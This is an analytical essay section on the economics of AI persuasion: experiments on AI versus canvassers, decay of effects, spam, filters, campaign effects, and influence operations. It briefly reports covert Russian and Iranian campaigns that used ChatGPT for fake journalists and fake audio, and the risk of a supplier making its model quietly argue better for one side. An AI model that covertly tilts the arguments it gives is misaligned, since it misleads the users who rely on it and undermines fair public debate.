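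The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but ranked last of eight for signatures, at 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies ranked first for signatures, at 23.7 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signatures mainly among people who did, so persuading opponents and getting supporters to act may need different conversations. The apparent lack of a link between changing opinions and winning signatures is uncertain, though, because all eight strategies did well on signatures, and the small differences between them make a link hard to detect.

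In their fourth experiment on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a chat, decided how much of it to give to the charity. The AI model, which was instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, raised giving by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

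Most of the AI's advantage came from larger donations. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with canvassers. Participants were also giving away money they had just received, and could give at most £1. Canvassers usually seek larger donations, so the experiment doesn't show that AI would raise three times as much on the street.

### How long the effect lasts

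In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants for their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. The effect on donations had disappeared for both when people got a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

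Most of the decline in persuasive effect seems to happen early. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect was left after one month, and Chen and colleagues found about the same for their chatbot. About 15 percent remained after ten months, though almost nothing would have if opinions had kept fading at that rate. Most people appear to return to their old view within weeks, while a few keep the new one.

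This fading makes a conversation in the last week before an election worth several times as much to a campaign as one the previous winter. It could also be a reason to talk to the same voters repeatedly, which costs little with AI. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations increase the total effect or only restore what has faded.

### What better persuasion does to demand

If AI persuades only as well as people do, it mostly replaces them. Suppose a charity values a new supporter at $40, and a canvasser wins one in every 15 conversations. Each conversation is worth $2.67, so the charity won't pay the $4 it costs in the earlier example. A chatbot that is equally persuasive and costs $3.68, as in Chen and colleagues' Facebook test, is still too expensive. A charity that values a supporter at $80 would already be paying canvassers, and it would switch to the chatbot.

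In the 2026 experiments, AI moved opinions 1.87 times as far as the professional canvassers did. If it were also 1.87 times as good at winning supporters, the chatbot would win one in eight of the people it talked to, and each conversation would be worth $5 to the first charity. The charity would then start paying for conversations that nobody was having before.

More persuasive text can lower the cost of each reply substantially even where AI saves almost nothing on the message itself. In the earlier example, writing was 3 percent of the cost of a mass text, so if AI wrote the text for free and it drew as many replies, each reply would cost 3 percent less. If the AI text also drew 20 percent more replies, each would cost 19 percent less.

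It doesn't follow that people would receive many more messages. Let q be how much more persuasive each attempt becomes, c its new cost as a share of the old one, and e the elasticity of demand for influence. The number of attempts then changes by a factor of:

q^(e − 1) / c^e

Suppose AI takes over the canvassers' work, and its conversations cost the same as theirs but are 1.87 times as persuasive. If the elasticity of demand for influence is 1.2, the number of conversations rises by 13 percent and influence rises to 2.1 times its previous level. If the elasticity is 0.5, influence still rises by 37 percent, but the number of conversations falls by 27 percent because the buyer needs fewer of them.

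These figures apply outside the experiment only if people there would be as attentive as the participants, who had signed up for paid studies. The median conversation on the policy issues took 14 minutes. The researchers paid participants £12 an hour, or about £2.80 for a conversation of that length.

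## Does more persuasion add up to more influence?

Influence grows much more slowly than the number of messages. People leave most extra messages unread, rivals counter many of the rest, and readers learn little about a sender from a message that costs nothing to send. The companies that run inboxes, phone networks and social media also decide which messages get through. Conversations with AI may avoid some of these limits, but only with people willing to talk.

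### What happened to spam

Spam was a nearly free way to persuade people long before AI. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million worldwide. Each dollar of their revenue therefore cost other people about $100. Rao and Reiley add that the damage would have been much larger if companies hadn't spent so much on blocking spam.

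The revenue estimate relies on computer scientists who infiltrated spammers' networks. In 2008, one team took over part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and followed 469 million of its emails. Most of them advertised an online pharmacy:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million |
| Emails that mail servers accepted | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the pharmacy's site | 10,522 |
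| Attempts to buy | 28 |

The 28 orders were worth about $2,700, or $8 per million emails. At ten cents per thousand emails, the price in the earlier fundraising example, sending them would have cost about $35,000. Better writing would not have closed that gap, because even if three times as many people had clicked and three times as many visitors had bought something, the 252 orders would have been worth about $25,000. Spam like this could pay only because the spammers were using other people's computers.

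Generative AI could change the economics of email scams after the first email, where the main cost has been human time. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains that so many scam emails tell implausible stories because every reply takes up the scammer's time, and an implausible story puts off all but the most gullible people. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a more believable email, two of them send $2,000 each, and each exchange takes $5 of the scammer's time. The scammer earns $4,000 and spends $5,000. If a chatbot handles the replies for 5 cents each, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the cost falls to $50 and the believable email becomes profitable.

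The same arithmetic applies to honest persuaders who could never afford to answer everyone who wrote back. But it doesn't help them get the first message read, which is where Storm lost nearly all of its audience. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people's exposure to online content varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. A sender who reaches ten times as many people will usually have more influence than one whose message is twice as persuasive.

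### Filters and carrier rules today

Modern email filters check the sender as well as the text. Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to prove that their mail comes from the address shown and to let people unsubscribe with one click. They also expect senders to keep complaints below three per thousand emails. Google applies its full rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses, and Microsoft introduced similar authentication requirements for Outlook in 2025.

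Older spam filters looked for the same text in many inboxes, and a language model can get around them by wording every email differently. Rewording doesn't change the sender's record, though. If a campaign goes from three appeals a week to thirty and annoys its list, even its best appeals can end up in the spam folder. The rules work less well against a known sender whose subscribers put up with a lot of email. They also do little against an organization that spreads its mail over many small, properly registered addresses.

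Texts face stricter controls. A business or campaign that sends bulk texts from an ordinary ten-digit number has to register and describe what it will send, and US carriers now block unregistered traffic. Political committees usually also need a code from Campaign Verify, a nonprofit that checks their identity. Registration costs little compared with carrier fees, so it mostly stops impostors and careless senders. It doesn't limit how often a registered campaign can text the same person before an election.

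Phone makers have added another barrier. Apple's iOS 26, released in September 2025, can put texts from unknown senders in a separate folder. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned before the release that the change could cost the party $500 million in donations. Campaigns still sent record volumes of texts in 2026, but those totals include texts filtered into folders that recipients may never open.

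AI phone calls have the least room to grow. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so a campaign needs a person's consent before using an AI voice to call their mobile phone. Shamaine Daniels' campaign had started using its AI caller two months earlier.

### When rivals cancel each other out

Campaign contact has a poor record of persuading voters, even when they notice it. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, calls, mail and ads, and reported nine new experiments. Its best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in a general election was zero. Some early contact changed minds, but the change had faded by Election Day. Campaigns did better in primaries and ballot measures,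 where voters can't simply follow their party.

Survey experiments show slightly larger effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. An ad moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points, though the change in vote choice could have been chance. Attack ads and positive ads had about the same effect, as did ads shown early and late in the race.

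Neither result is evidence that rival messages cancel out as they do in the contest model. A field experiment compares people who got an extra visit with people who didn't, and both groups hear from the other side. If the visit had worked, the two groups would have differed. So Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero means that one more contact had no effect, perhaps because voters already knew which party they preferred. If messages cancelled out, each side's would work but neither side would gain, and a campaign that stopped advertising while its opponent carried on would lose votes.

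To test whether opposing ads cancel out, researchers have to compare places where one side advertised more than the other. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) did this in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, using races from 2000 to 2018 and comparing neighboring counties in different television markets and the same counties over time. Candidates who ran more ads than their opponents gained votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by turning out their own supporters. The gains were much larger in lower offices than in presidential races. This result fits the contest model better than a finding of no effect would, since the advantage comes from outspending the opponent.

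How much voters already know seems to explain part of the difference between offices. In 2020, voters knew less about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump, and Broockman and Kalla (2023) found in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?* that information about Biden moved them more. A candidate for state treasurer is far less familiar to voters than either of them. If only one candidate in such a race uses AI well, voters may hear a new message and no reply.

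Another later study weakens the idea that all ads are about equally good. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which campaigns had tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 people. The ads' effects differed by small but useful amounts, and popular theories of what makes an ad work did a poor job of predicting which would do best, so campaigns had to test the ads to find out.

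In experiments, conversations with AI moved opinions much further than these ads did, at least for a short time. But these larger effects could still cancel out if both parties' chatbots talk to the same undecided voter.

### Messages that lose value because they are cheap

Some messages persuade because they take effort. A careful cover letter suggests that the applicant wants the job and can write. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is informative only as long as weaker or less interested applicants find such a letter harder to write.

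Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to that signal on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. They used a language model to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay more for workers with well-tailored applications before chatbots arrived, but not afterwards.

Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and simulated a version in which written applications give no information about ability. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 percent less often than in the market before chatbots, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. These results depend on how well the model describes employers, but they show that employers can end up worse informed when every letter is better written.

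Many messages persuade partly by showing that someone made an effort. A legislator who gets a personal letter learns that at least one voter cared enough to write. David Kloiber's AI letters in Kentucky may have impressed people partly because a letter that mentions the recipient's translations of Euripides looks as if it took an hour to write. Once voters know that a campaign can produce 20,000 such letters, the next one should impress them less.

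Recipients may take a while to adjust to AI persuasion. In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation*, Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 advocacy emails, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, to more than 7,000 state legislators. Legislators couldn't easily tell which were which, and their response rate was less than two percentage points lower for the AI emails. The first senders to use AI therefore get nearly the same response for less money. But a legislator who can't tell real letters from generated ones has reason to give less weight to all of them.

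In Zhang and Zhang's model, trust is a stock that unreliable content uses up. Checking a claim makes the system more reliable for everyone, but the person who checks isn't rewarded for that, so people check too little. The model has no data behind it, but it describes a real problem for honest persuaders. A truthful charity loses credibility when other senders are untruthful.

Readers probably discount arguments less. They can weigh a fact about a carbon tax without caring how long the writer took over it, and in the experiments, labeling a message as AI-written barely changed how persuasive it was. So cheap writing should hurt appeals that depend on sincerity or effort, such as personal notes and letters to Congress, more than those that depend on information. It should also raise the value of things that are still hard to fake, such as turning up at a meeting.

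### Getting past the gatekeepers

Covert propaganda is a hard test of the idea that cheap messages bring influence, because its operators have few scruples about sending many messages and don't need readers' permission. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

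The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. They also used it to invent seven journalists and pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict to real publications. Roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

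That is about seven articles a month, which one busy freelancer could write. The comments were the part AI made nearly free, and they achieved little. The articles reached an audience because an editor had accepted them, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, notes that many also drew few comments or reactions.

The Russian campaign went further. It ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under the name of an invented director, Mia Clark. The center's local staff in Latin America produced most of its material and seem to have had no idea who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for internal reports, which discussed wages, hiring and firing, and to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026, a supposed employee of the state water company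 said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied it. In Ecuador, the group spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians.

OpenAI rates the impact of such operations from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. It gave a 1 to an operation that had made false claims on X about the security of ChatGPT users' data, because most of its posts got little or no response and the claims never left the platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian project, which promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute and reached relatively small audiences.

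The highest-scoring campaign also used the most human work. OpenAI said both October operations resembled operations from before AI, with AI making some steps easier. But OpenAI sees only the operations that use its models and that it catches, so its sample leaves out the most careful groups and those that run open models on their own computers. The rating also measures how far a claim spread. Officials' denial of the water rumor shows that they noticed it, but doesn't show whether people in La Paz believed it.

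Gatekeepers don't always want to keep such material out. In Zhang and Zhang's model, a platform earns money from whatever holds people's attention and pays for moderation itself, so it may moderate less than would be best for society. Gatekeepers can also favor some honest senders over others without meaning to. Iqbal and colleagues (2022) signed up for candidates' emails before the 2020 election and found that Gmail sent far more of the right-wing candidates' emails to spam, while Outlook and Yahoo sent more of the left-wing candidates' emails there. Such differences in filtering could matter more to a campaign than any improvement in its writing.

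Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to ask for more proof of identity as AI improves, which would keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching many of its targets. It would also give more power to the companies that do the checking. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators got around that with VPNs, which hide a user's location.

### Who gains from cheaper persuasion?

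Small groups gain the most in one sense, since AI gives them something they couldn't buy before. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap, widely available persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that AI could similarly help populist movements in the United States, which have been short of skilled writers because people who write and produce media there lean left. AI could partly ease that shortage.

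How far lower production costs close the gap depends on what share of the money goes to delivery. Take an activist group with $5,000 and a rival company with $5 million. Before AI, the group spends $3,000 on producing its messages and $2,000 on delivering them, while the company spends $300,000 and $4.7 million. The company buys 2,350 times as much delivery. If AI cuts the production bills to $100 and $30,000, the company buys about 1,000 times as much. The group's delivery has more than doubled relative to the company's, but the group still can't compete in any channel where reach costs money. It does better where delivery is free, such as in email to its own members or posts that people choose to share.

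AI also strengthens the advantages of large actors. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing ads mostly benefits campaigns rich enough to show the winning ad widely. Training a persuasive chatbot favors rich actors too, because it requires records of how real people's opinions changed. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour per participant. A government or large company could afford that, but a school board candidate couldn't. This advantage might be temporary, though, because chatbots trained on those chats could later be sold cheaply.

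The third possible winner is the supplier. If both sides of a contest use the same few AI models, a supplier can tilt the result by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this would concentrate power even if every campaign had equal access. It would be fairly easy to detect a model refusing to write for one side, but hard to detect it arguing slightly better for the other unless outsiders regularly tested the models on both sides of the same questions. Competition among suppliers would limit this power, as would freely available models if they stayed close to the best ones.

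Citizens could also gain if AI persuasion gives them more information than they would otherwise have had. Hackenburg and colleagues stress that AI persuasion must be compared with the messages it replaces, many of which are already selective or misleading. In their experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

### How far would elites move opinion?

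Most arguments about who gains assume that a powerful group wants to win people over. *Polarization by Design* reaches a stranger conclusion by assuming that the group needs majority support but may later want a different policy.

In the model, getting its way on a policy is worth H to the ruling group. Shifting public support by x points costs c(x), which rises ever more steeply as x grows. The group will pay for a shift only if it costs less than H, so the furthest it will ever move opinion to win a single policy is Δ, where:

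c(Δ) = H

Suppose H is $100 million and a shift of x points costs x² million dollars, so Δ is 10 points. The group wants a policy that 60 percent of people already support, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone today. But it has an even chance of wanting the opposite policy next time, and bringing support down to 50 percent would then cost $100 million. (At exactly 50 percent, the group can choose either policy.) If it spends $11 million now to lower support for its own policy to about 57 percent, the later cost falls to $44 million. Its expected total cost, ignoring interest, drops from $50 million to $33 million.

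With a larger majority, say 70 percent in favor of the policy, the group would at first leave opinion alone. If AI then cuts the cost of every shift by three quarters, Δ doubles to 20 points, and the group finds it worthwhile to bring support down from 70 percent to about 63. Cheaper persuasion therefore leads the group to target majorities that were previously too large to be worth shifting.

With two opposed parties that take turns in power, the ruling party also has to worry about what its successor will do. Pushing support far enough from 50 percent puts the policy beyond the rival's reach. Using the same numbers, suppose that 58 percent support the ruling party's policy. Putting it out of reach gives the party an even chance of getting what it wants next time, which is worth $50 million:

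| Cost of shifting opinion | How far the rival can afford to move it | What the ruling party does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 points | Raises support to 60%, for $4 million |
| 75% lower | 20 points | Raises support to 70%, for $36 million |
| 96% lower | 50 points | Leaves support at 58% |

In the last row, only unanimous support would be safe, and reaching it would cost $71 million. So a moderate price cut makes the public more united, but after a very large cut there is no longer a reason to unite it. In the paper's simulations with a long horizon, the public also ends up evenly split when persuasion is cheap for both parties, though the outcome at intermediate prices depends on the stakes and on how predictable the future is.

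The result depends on opinions staying where the elite leaves them. In experiments, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation disappears within months, and a split that fades has little value as insurance. The model also puts no limits on attention and lets only the party in power persuade anyone. "Polarized" here means close to 50-50 on one question, so an evenly divided public with no hostility counts as fully polarized. I would therefore treat the result as an argument about motives. A powerful group may have reasons to spend money on persuasion even when doing so doesn't increase support for its current position.

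### Are the fears overstated?

Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people have exaggerated what AI will do to elections. They say political messages have always had small effects, and that this is likely to continue whoever writes them. People already had far more content than they could read, so producing more doesn't mean they take in more. Tailoring messages to individuals also adds little, they argue. In the 2024 elections, campaigns mostly used AI for routine work, and the predicted surge in decisive fakes didn't happen.

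The evidence in this section supports them on ads, emails, comments and mass texts. Their argument is weaker for conversation, because the small effects they cite come mostly from brief or one-way contact. Campaigns seldom had long conversations with voters because they couldn't afford them. Researchers who arranged such conversations got better results. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that ten-minute conversations with canvassers about transgender people changed Miami voters' attitudes for at least three months. The study covered one issue and about 500 voters, and it didn't test a choice between candidates. But it suggests that campaign contact has a weak record partly because of the kind of contact campaigns could afford.

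AI assistants could also avoid the cost of finding people to talk to, since hundreds of millions of people already use a chatbot every week. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people come to trust it on questions they can't check. Such an assistant wouldn't need to change anyone's mind permanently, because people would come back before the effect wore off. But the companies that make these assistants control them, not campaigns, which again suggests that suppliers have the most to gain.

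The numbers for campaigns in 2026 are still small. Marty Santalucia's company reported 20,000 to 30,000 AI conversations with voters from 2.5 million texts. If those conversations raised support by 5 points, as in Chen and colleagues' follow-up after a month, they would have added 1,000 to 1,500 supporters across all of the company's clients.

A campaign would need about 60,000 conversations to gain 3,000 supporters, enough to decide a close House race. At Santalucia's rates, that takes 6 million texts and $180,000 in carrier fees, which many candidates in close races could afford. But a House district has only about 600,000 adults, so each would get ten texts, and the people most willing to reply would probably have done so after the first or second.
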